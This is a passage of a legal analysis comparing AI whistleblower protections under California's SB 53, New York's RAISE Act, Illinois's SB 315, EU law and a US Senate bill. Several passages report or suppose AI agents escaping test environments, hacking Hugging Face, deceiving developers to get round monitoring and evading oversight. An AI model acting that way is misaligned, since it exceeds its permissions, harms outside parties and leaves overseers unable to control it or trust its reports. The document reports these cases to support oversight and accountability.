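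### Contracts and anonymous reports

A frontier developer may not make, adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Because the ban covers enforcement, a company should not be able to rely on an agreement its staff signed before 2026.

OpenAI's old contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to whistleblowers who complained to the SEC in 2024. SB 53 forbids such a condition when a covered employee wants to report a catastrophic danger. It does not forbid the non-disparagement clause that OpenAI also used, except where the clause would block a protected report. Because SB 53 refers only to "an employee", it is uncertain how far it protects someone who has already left.

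Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a slightly easier standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response, so it needs a way to contact someone it cannot identify. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

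The duty to inform directors makes it harder for management to suppress a complaint. Under OpenAI's own policy, the Compliance department decides which safety concerns reach the board. But SB 53 does not require the company to finish an investigation by any date, offer an appeal or send the report to anyone outside the company, a step the signatories of the Right to Warn letter had wanted.

Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a permanent notice in the workplace or by sending a yearly letter that each employee acknowledges. If a company chooses letters, an engineer who never receives one has good reason to suspect that her employer does not consider her covered.

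### Proving retaliation

SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, so an employee need only show that her report played some part in her punishment. The company must then prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence.

Tomek Korbak blames his dismissal from OpenAI on his internal warnings about monitoring. If he sued under SB 53, he would have to show that he was a covered employee, that he had warned someone with authority over him, and that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger or a violation. His messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, would not count as protected reports. If the internal warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, for example over his use of Signal, and it would need far stronger evidence for that than it has given the public.

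An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order could matter a great deal because lawsuits can take years, and Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted more than ten.

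It is less clear whether she could recover lost pay. SB 53 provides for court orders and legal fees but does not mention damages, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) concludes that these are the only remedies she can get under the law. SB 53's remedies add to those in other California laws, so an employee who reported a violation could also claim damages under section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. She could not do so if the danger she reported broke no law, and might then have to argue that her dismissal violated public policy, which is a broader and less predictable claim. Employees who report such dangers are the ones SB 53 helps most in reporting, but they may find it hardest to get compensation.

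### What companies must publish and report

A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from models it runs only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach".

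When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An employee who suspects that a redaction hides a bad result can therefore direct the attorney general to the unredacted text.

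Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The duty covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
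- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Most of these categories apply only after someone has been hurt. OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries and no known damage near $1 billion when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that fit the last category. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have disclosed a series of other escapes by their agents, often weeks or months later and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. A duty to report serious near misses would have been more useful to the state than one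 that mostly applies after people are hurt.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. The penalty clause covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework, but not retaliation. It also does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must report incidents too.

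### When a company breaks its own framework

SB 53 legally obliges large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Suppose a framework promises that, after every major update, the company will repeat a test of whether its model can help with bioweapons, and a manager skips the test to meet a launch date. Before 2026, an employee who complained might have been able to point only to a broken promise. Now the company has violated SB 53, and a covered employee can report it to the attorney general. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the test and the company skipped it, but does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

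Section 1102.5 also protects staff outside the covered roles, since it applies to any employee who reports a violation of law to a suitable recipient. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of these staff to report violations of SB 53 itself.

The company still controls what the framework requires. It has 30 days after making a material change to publish the new version and its justification. A developer that no longer wants to repeat the bioweapons test can therefore delete the promise before it skips the test, as long as it justifies the change afterwards. A company may also prefer vague promises because they are harder to break.

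OpenAI has already faced an accusation that depended on such wording. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI rated a "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop high-risk models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

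OpenAI answered that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also operate independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had no definitive test for such autonomy, but it said that substitute tests and its own experts' judgement showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents.

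An employee who had helped write the framework would know better than either side what it was intended to mean. SB 53 would protect her if she told the attorney general and had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken its commitment. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which might excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI about its compliance, but it makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

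The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Who and what the law leaves out

An employee's protection under California law depends on both her job and what she has found. The table covers only disclosures to recipients that the relevant statute allows.

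| | Breach of the framework or another SB 53 duty | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Smaller danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Other employee | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Outside SB 53 | Outside SB 53 | Outside SB 53 |

Suppose a product engineer with no safety duties finds customer logs in which a model gave several users working advice on how to spread a pathogen. Her company's framework does not address the problem. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team who took the logs to the attorney general, but it would not protect her for doing the same. She would be safer passing the logs to the colleague and hoping that he reports them, though SB 53 does not expressly protect her for that either.

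Contractors have a similar problem. Companies often hire outsiders to attack a model before its release, and these contractors may be the first to discover a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers contractors, which goes beyond what the legislature required.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some serious dangers. Reuters reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Such harm would not qualify even if it affected thousands of people, because SB 53 requires a single incident and these people would be hurt separately. A model that taught a criminal gang to shut down a city's water supply might not qualify either, because SB 53 counts cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the gang would be directing this one.

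SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, even if the employee first tells the attorney general and nothing happens. British law may protect a worker in that position if she acts reasonably. California also exempts employee reports from its public records law, so the public might never learn of a warning that officials decided not to act on.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy term in a military contract might therefore override an employee's rights, although a report to a federal authority would be less likely to conflict with that term.

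### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is the first a state has filed over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters. Bonta does not name SB 53 on the first page of the complaint. He could still use a breach of SB 53 to support his unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law also forbids business practices that violate other laws.

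Several of his allegations resemble violations of SB 53. He says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. OpenAI would have broken SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework, or if its public statements about monitoring concerned catastrophic risk and it could not show they were reasonable and made in good faith.

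The choice of law affects how much OpenAI might have to pay. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But he might count far more violations under the unfair competition law, for example one for each customer OpenAI misled. He also wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models properly and test them in secure environments. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention such orders.

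Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all of them. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI's staff probably know about many incidents that the state still cannot examine.

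California Attorney General Bonta's office encouraged anyone with information about such incidents to contact it (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An OpenAI engineer outside the safety teams would need to word a report carefully, because section 1102.5 might not protect her if she said only that the company's tests were frightening.

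Neither the Midas Project's complaint nor Bonta's lawsuit has yet led to a ruling that a company broke SB 53. From 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports he has reviewed, which should provide better information about such reports.

### SB 1047 and the changes that opponents won

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was complying with the law. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. Its definition of critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, including attacks for which a model gave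 precise instructions. The bill would probably have covered the gang's attack on the water supply.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that it was important to get AI regulation right, and he asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Wiener based SB 53 on the experts' report. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 37–0.

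As of September 2025, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups supported it.

The Assembly committee listed the changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns:

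| Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | None |
| Independent audits from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | $1 million |
| "Large" developers had revenue above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Companies published risk assessments of internal models | Companies send confidential summaries to the state |
| Some incidents counted without actual harm | Most require actual harm |

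Removing contractors from SB 53 did little to protect trade secrets and discouraged warnings from people who test models for a living. Companies already give some contractors access to those secrets, and the bill would have protected only their confidential reports to officials and people inside the company. Opponents could have argued that contractors work for several companies and might carry secrets between them, but the list does not explain why they wanted each change.

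In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) instead asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed either a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for AI, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. It also asked the state to exempt smaller developers. It argued that this would protect residents while promoting innovation globally. Developers that operate in many places have a fair complaint about filing similar reports under different rules, but OpenAI's proposal could have let a company satisfy a state law by negotiating a voluntary agreement with a federal agency.

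Legislators accepted only a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's incident rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard also violates SB 53. Legislators answered the argument that voluntary reporting was enough by stating in the signed law that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

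### New York's RAISE Act

Amendments in 2026 gave New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, much the same model as California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill originally also barred retaliation against employees who warned of a substantial risk of critical harm, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025). The final act does not appear to include this protection. Lawmakers may have considered it unnecessary because the state had expanded its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, in 2021.

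Section 740 protects an employee who reports something that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety (Nixon Peabody, *New York Expands Protections for Whistleblowers*, 2021). It does not require 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to JD Supra's *Q. As a New York employer, what do I need to know*. The product engineer who found dangerous advice about a pathogen in her company's logs and an outside tester would therefore both have a better chance of protection in New York than in California.

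New York law usually requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about a problem before she goes to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law With Sweeping Amendments* describes exceptions, such as when she reasonably believes that her supervisor would destroy the evidence, or already knows about the problem and will not fix it. She has two years to sue and can recover lost pay, which California's SB 53 does not mention.

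New York relies on section 740, which does not require the anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that California designed for AI companies. Under section 740, an employee must also persuade a court that an uncertain danger from a model is "specific" enough. If she can show that her company broke the RAISE Act, she can avoid that argument by reporting a violation of law instead.

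### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes most of its definitions and thresholds from the California and New York laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it adds mandatory outside audits and stronger duties on internal whistleblower reports.

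| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Employee protection in the AI law | For covered employees | Apparently none | For covered employees |
| General whistleblower law | Reports of violations | Reports of violations or specific dangers | Reports of violations or specific dangers |
| Internal channel required by the AI law | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
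| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois's SB 315 protects covered employees and requires internal reporting processes for them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The legislature also amended the Illinois Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of SB 315 violations. As in California, employers must tell staff about their rights through a workplace notice or a yearly letter, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.

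Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315. It creates no private right of action, meaning that individuals cannot sue under it, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. This matters less for employees because the Whistleblower Act lets workers bring their own claims. An employee punished for reporting a broken safety framework could probably sue without waiting for the attorney general.

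From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks, and to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53. An audit could reveal a skipped test without an employee having to risk her job by reporting it. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, so Illinois officials may soon have to decide whether a relationship like Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture disqualifies an auditor.

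## European Union law on reporting AI breaches

The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI law, whatever their job. California's SB 53 covers only employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, but in the EU an engineer with no safety duties can qualify, and so can a contractor. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on companies. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

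### How Article 87 works

Article 87 is a single sentence that applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The legislators applied existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. These rules have explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

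For frontier developers, the most important duties are in Article 55. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
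- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

These duties narrow the gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal. If a company releases a model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, its failure to reduce a systemic risk may be a breach. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch give a similar example, in which an employee reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

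The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope, but she does not have to prove the breach. It would still help her to name the duty she thinks the company has broken and explain why she thinks so.

### What the Directive covered before August 2026

The Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection, data protection and the security of networks and information systems. An employee could therefore report that her company had unlawfully trained a model on medical records. To report that a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, she had to connect the danger to one of those fields.

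The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and for the next year companies' staff could not be sure they were protected if they reported a breach. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the Directive's protection would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act until August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission's caution was reasonable, because the Directive lists the product-safety laws it covers in an annex and the AI Act had not been added.

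### Who can report, and what counts

The Directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of subcontractors and suppliers, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees. It also protects former staff who report what they learned while they worked there, and job applicants who report what they learned during recruitment. An outside tester whom a company hires to attack its model would be protected too. California's legislators removed protection for such testers from SB 53.

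The Directive also protects people who help someone report a breach, and colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish in that person's place. If a product engineer found customer logs that suggested a breach of the AI Act, the Directive would protect her if she reported them, and would probably protect her as a helper if she passed them to a colleague who reported them.

The report must contain information about a breach, which can be a reasonable suspicion. The breach may have happened already or be very likely to happen, and it can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. Evidence that a company tried to conceal a breach also counts. A bare opinion does not count, so a researcher who says only that her company is moving too fast is no better protected under the Directive than under British law.

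### Reporting to the company or an authority

Any private company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reporting breaches. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. It has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to explain what it has done or plans to do, and why.

OpenAI sets no deadline for its informal reviews of AI safety concerns. If a concern at one of its larger European offices is a suspected breach of the AI Act, the Directive's deadlines should still apply. These allow more time than the monthly updates California requires, but the Directive also obliges the company to give reasons.

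The threshold applies to each legal entity, so an American developer's small European subsidiary may not need a channel. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. National governments can require channels at some smaller companies. A company must open its channel to its own workers but need not open it to contractors or former staff. The Directive still protects people without access to a channel, and they can report to an authority.

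Anyone can report straight to an authority, although governments must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and they see no risk of retaliation. Under New York law, by contrast, employees are usually expected to try to tell their employer first. In the EU, the authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. It must also tell the person who reported the breach the final outcome of any investigation, under procedures set by national law.

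### When an employee can go public

The Directive lets an employee go public in the three situations that OpenAI's European appendix describes: she reported earlier and nobody acted in time, she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would be unsafe or useless, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. In the first situation, the Directive requires her to have reported to an authority, although Koivula and Koch's summary suggests that a purely internal report is enough.

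Suppose a researcher in Paris learns that a released model gives users working instructions for making a nerve agent. She would have a good argument for going straight to a newspaper, since people could act on the instructions at any time. If she instead feared that the company's next model could do this, she would find it harder to show an imminent or manifest danger. She might have to report to an authority and wait up to six months, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

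Even so, these rules give her a route to the public that SB 53 does not.

### The burden of proof and void waivers

Suppose a company passes an engineer over for promotion six months after she reported a breach. She must show that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the company retaliated, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its decision.

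The Directive gives the employee a better starting point than even the American contributing-factor test, under which the employee must show a causal link. But the American test then requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer, while the Directive sets no standard of proof for the employer.

The directive's long list of forms of retaliation includes threats, bad references, damage to someone's reputation on social media and industry-wide blacklisting by informal agreement. Governments must provide full compensation and access to remedies, including temporary ones while a case continues. They must also penalise employers who retaliate, obstruct reports or bring vexatious lawsuits against reporters. People who knowingly report false information also face penalties.

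A confidentiality agreement does not prevent an employee from making a protected report. She may disclose secret information, including trade secrets, if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal a breach. A researcher who reports a skipped test could therefore hand over the test plan, but she would struggle to justify attaching the model's entire design. She remains liable if she committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

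No agreement or company policy can take these rights away. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not make an employee give up her right to report a breach, even if she signed it to keep her equity. An arbitration clause signed before the dispute could not remove her rights either. The ban on waivers would not cancel the rest of the exit agreement, so a promise never to criticise the company might still apply to her opinions, subject to national law.

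### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online reporting channel for insiders, which AIWI called the first in the world dedicated to AI. AIWI had given limited advice on the channel's policies, so its assessment was not fully independent.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is open to people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These systems include products that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise most other systems.

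An insider can write in any official EU language and attach documents. She can remain anonymous while she follows the progress of her report and answers questions through a secure inbox. AIWI reported that three staff members receive all reports and need her consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. If her company identifies her anyway, the Directive protects her as if she had signed the report.

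| Recipient | Acknowledgement | Feedback | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 50 or more workers | 7 days | Within 3 months of acknowledgement | Depends on national law |
| National authority | 7 days | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | Depends on national law |
| AI Office | 7 working days | 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases | Accepted |

The AI Office also aims to tell the reporter within 14 working days whether it has authority to handle her case, according to eucrim. If it doesn't, it can refer her to a national channel. In cases it can handle, the Office has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from the developer, test the model, and restrict or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin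 Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Neither source connects the requests to a whistleblower. Under the Act, a developer can be fined for answering such a request with incorrect or misleading information. An employee who knows that her company's answer is false therefore has a specific violation to report.

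The AI Office's capacity is limited. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It also cannot reinstate a dismissed employee, who would have to go to a national court or authority.

There are no known public figures on how many people have used the channel or what their reports led to. The Directive calls for yearly statistics from governments on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office. The Commission could still publish an anonymised summary, as California's attorney general must from 2027.

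Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must give their names and cannot use it to report breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of those duties through a third channel.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, provides that detail. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they meet their duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but still has to comply with Article 55, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

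The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law. A signatory that departs from the Code may still have met its legal duty by other means.

Under SB 53, a developer that skips a test promised in its safety framework has broken the law. Signatories to the Code promise to implement their frameworks and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming them. At least once a year after releasing a model, they must also assess whether they followed the framework and record any lapses. But breaking one of these promises does not automatically breach the AI Act. An employee who reports the skipped test would be safer if she also explained why the company can no longer properly assess its risks, which Article 55 requires.

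Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making it readily available to them, "such as by publishing it on their website" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Another example is allowing staff to challenge decisions internally, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

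These are examples, so a signatory could argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. It could also post the policy on an internal site that outsiders cannot read. That may explain how Google could sign the Code even though Google DeepMind still had no public whistleblowing policy in June 2026. California's requirement to provide a yearly letter or permanent notice is firmer. However, a weak policy does not reduce anyone's rights under the Directive, and Samwald and colleagues say explicitly that Measure 8.3 leaves those rights intact.

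### Serious incidents

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
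| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A cyberattack can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would fit these categories more easily than it would fit California's. Under the Code, signatories should also record relevant information before an incident occurs, because logs may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the harm. An employee who sees a company delete such logs would have something concrete to report.

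OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside companies before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November 2026, the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which was Tomek Korbak's concern at OpenAI.

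The Commission, working from Brussels, will find it hard to check the answers. In an open letter that month, three civil-society groups and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### Differences between countries

The AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but directives take effect through national laws, so an employee in Dublin relies mainly on Irish rules. All 27 countries had passed such laws by July 2025. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several of them deficient, including in the subjects they covered and their protection against retaliation. Countries also differ in how readily they protect public disclosures and in whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

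Some countries may also have been slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, noted that Ireland had not yet named a body to receive reports about AI, though its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take reports in general. An employee could argue that Article 87 protects her even if her country has not updated its law, but a court would settle the point only after she had taken the risk of reporting.

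Koivula and Koch expected reports through national authorities to carry the strongest protection. But the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, so an employee should not lose her rights by going to the AI Office. She might still ask a lawyer which route is safer in her country.

### Staff outside the EU

Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States or the United Kingdom. They can use the AI Office's channel, but according to AIWI they have no EU protection against retaliation unless EU law governs their contract, whatever their citizenship. An engineer in San Francisco would therefore depend on the AI Office keeping her identity secret.

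American law may not protect an American employee who reports to Brussels either. SB 53 does not cover reports to a foreign regulator. She might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information also showed that the company had misled investors, but she would have to report to the SEC separately. OpenAI's voluntary policy may be more useful to her, because the company promises not to punish staff who report to an outside authority and does not limit this to American authorities.

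### Dangers that break no EU rule

The Directive protects people who report breaches, so it may not cover reports of a danger that the AI Act does not regulate. According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether risks that arise only from internal deployment would qualify.

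Suppose a researcher in Munich finds that a model her company uses only internally has learned to evade its monitoring. If the company plans to sell the model, she can argue that the company is already required to manage the risk, because signatories of the Code accept that risk management covers a model's whole life, including development before release. If the company does not plan to release the model, she may have no breach to report.

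The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. Besides suspected breaches, it welcomes information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The researcher could send such a report in good faith and later learn that it did not qualify for protection. She should stay anonymous and, before sending anything, ask a lawyer whether the danger can be connected to a specific duty in EU law.

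## Bills in the United States Congress

No federal law yet protects AI employees specifically, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must rely mostly on the laws of the state where she works. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would give staff the same protection throughout the country. Two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft that Anthropic circulated privately, deal mainly with what companies must report about their models. Both could also override state laws that some employees now rely on.

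### Two kinds of report

S. 1792 would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. Technology counts as emerging if it at least roughly matches the state of the art at the time.

An engineer could report that dozens of contractors share one password to the server holding her company's newest model, even if nobody has stolen anything. She would not have to show that the model is dangerous. The definition fits theft better than an AI system escaping by itself. If the model copied itself to an outside server, the lapse would probably count only if it could also let a person or organisation acquire the model.

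An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law in connection with AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

Reporting a breach of state law does not by itself qualify an employee for protection. If a company skips a test that it promised in its safety framework, it may violate California's SB 53 but no federal law. An employee who reported this would need to show that skipping the test left a specific danger unaddressed, or rely on California's protections.

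The danger provision would help in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which Sayidali and colleagues use as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that the company's agents could break out of their test environment and had warned a government body. To be protected under S. 1792, she would have needed to reasonably believe that OpenAI was failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

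The wording might not protect the first person to notice a danger. If a researcher finds that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent and tells her manager the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond. A judge might well protect her anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering reports of the danger itself.

### How specific the danger must be

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already interpreted it. Teresa Chambers, the head of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative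 or improbable conditions does not qualify. In 2011 the board that hears federal employment disputes ordered the government to reinstate Chambers.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic, whereas SB 53 does when the danger breaks no law. S. 1792 would therefore protect warnings about much smaller harms, but not necessarily about more uncertain ones. A researcher who reports that a released model is helping users poison people would have a strong case, but one who warns that self-improving AI will escape human control in a few years might not, because a judge could call that danger speculative.

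### Who could report, and to whom

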